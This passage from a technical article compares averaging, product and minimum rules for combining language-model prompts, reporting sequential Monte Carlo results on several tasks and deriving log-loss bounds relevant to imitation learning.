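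Chan and colleagues use *sequential Monte Carlo* to approximate a sample from the whole-text product, since drawing a component at random doesn't produce one. Their program writes several texts in parallel, usually ten, and regularly replaces those that are unlikely under the combined distribution with copies of more likely ones. In one test, a single Llama model took 0.33 seconds per answer and this method took 4.6. Combining models with different tokenizers byte by byte took between 76 and 155 seconds.

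The experiments covered word sorting, database queries, structured documents, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Each experiment combined two prompts for the same model. Testing Llama, Qwen and Phi models on each task gave 15 comparisons. The minimum was more accurate than the average in all 15. The product was more accurate than the average in 14 and tied with it in one.

The minimum beat the better of the two prompts in nine of the 15 comparisons, but in none of the three with multiple-choice questions. On word sorting with Llama, the two prompts scored 37.1% and 35.9% on their own, while their average scored 37.5%, their product 41.2% and their minimum 43.2%. On mathematics with Qwen, the better prompt scored 84.8% and the minimum 79.1%.

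The approximation also distorts some results. An exact average cannot be more accurate than its better component, yet on database queries with Llama the approximate average scored 39.3% when neither prompt scored above 36.9%. Chan and colleagues found that the average's accuracy approaches the theoretical value as the number of parallel texts grows. An error of more than two percentage points is still a reason to be cautious about the smaller gains, though the minimum gained 5.5 points on the same task.

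Requiring agreement helps on these tests because each question has correct answers. Two prompts are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on the same mistake, so the requirement filters out errors. But a person who says yes half of the time is not making a mistake the other half. A rule that raises the rate of yes to 82% imitates that person less well, even if it removes the insults.

### What happens to the log N bound

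For a generalized mean over whole texts with equal weights, the definitions directly give an upper limit on log loss:

| Rule | Upper limit on its loss for any text |
|---|---|
| Average | The smallest component loss plus ln N |
| Product | The average of the component losses |
| Minimum | The largest component loss |

The limits for the product and the minimum hold because the probabilities add up to at most 1 before rescaling, so rescaling cannot increase the loss. If one of two components loses 500 nats more than the other on a document, the product is only guaranteed to stay within 250 nats of the better one, and the minimum within 500. If a component gives the document probability zero, the product and the minimum have infinite loss.

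Bayesian weights do not restore the bound, because a large loss can occur before the weights adjust. Suppose two equally weighted components predict a single token with two possible values. The first gives the correct value probability 0.5, and the second gives it one in a trillion. The average gives it 0.25, so its regret relative to the first component is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the most the bound allows. The product gives it about one in a million, for a regret of 13 nats, and the minimum gives it two in a trillion, for a regret of 26 nats.

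But an imitator can use different rules for predicting and for acting. The method of Cohen and colleagues uses the posterior weights of an ordinary Bayes mixture. If the imitator also records that mixture's prediction whenever the person makes a choice, the total log loss of those predictions is at most ln N more than the best component's. The minimum affects only what the imitator does unaided, so its high log loss does not interfere with learning which components predict the person well.
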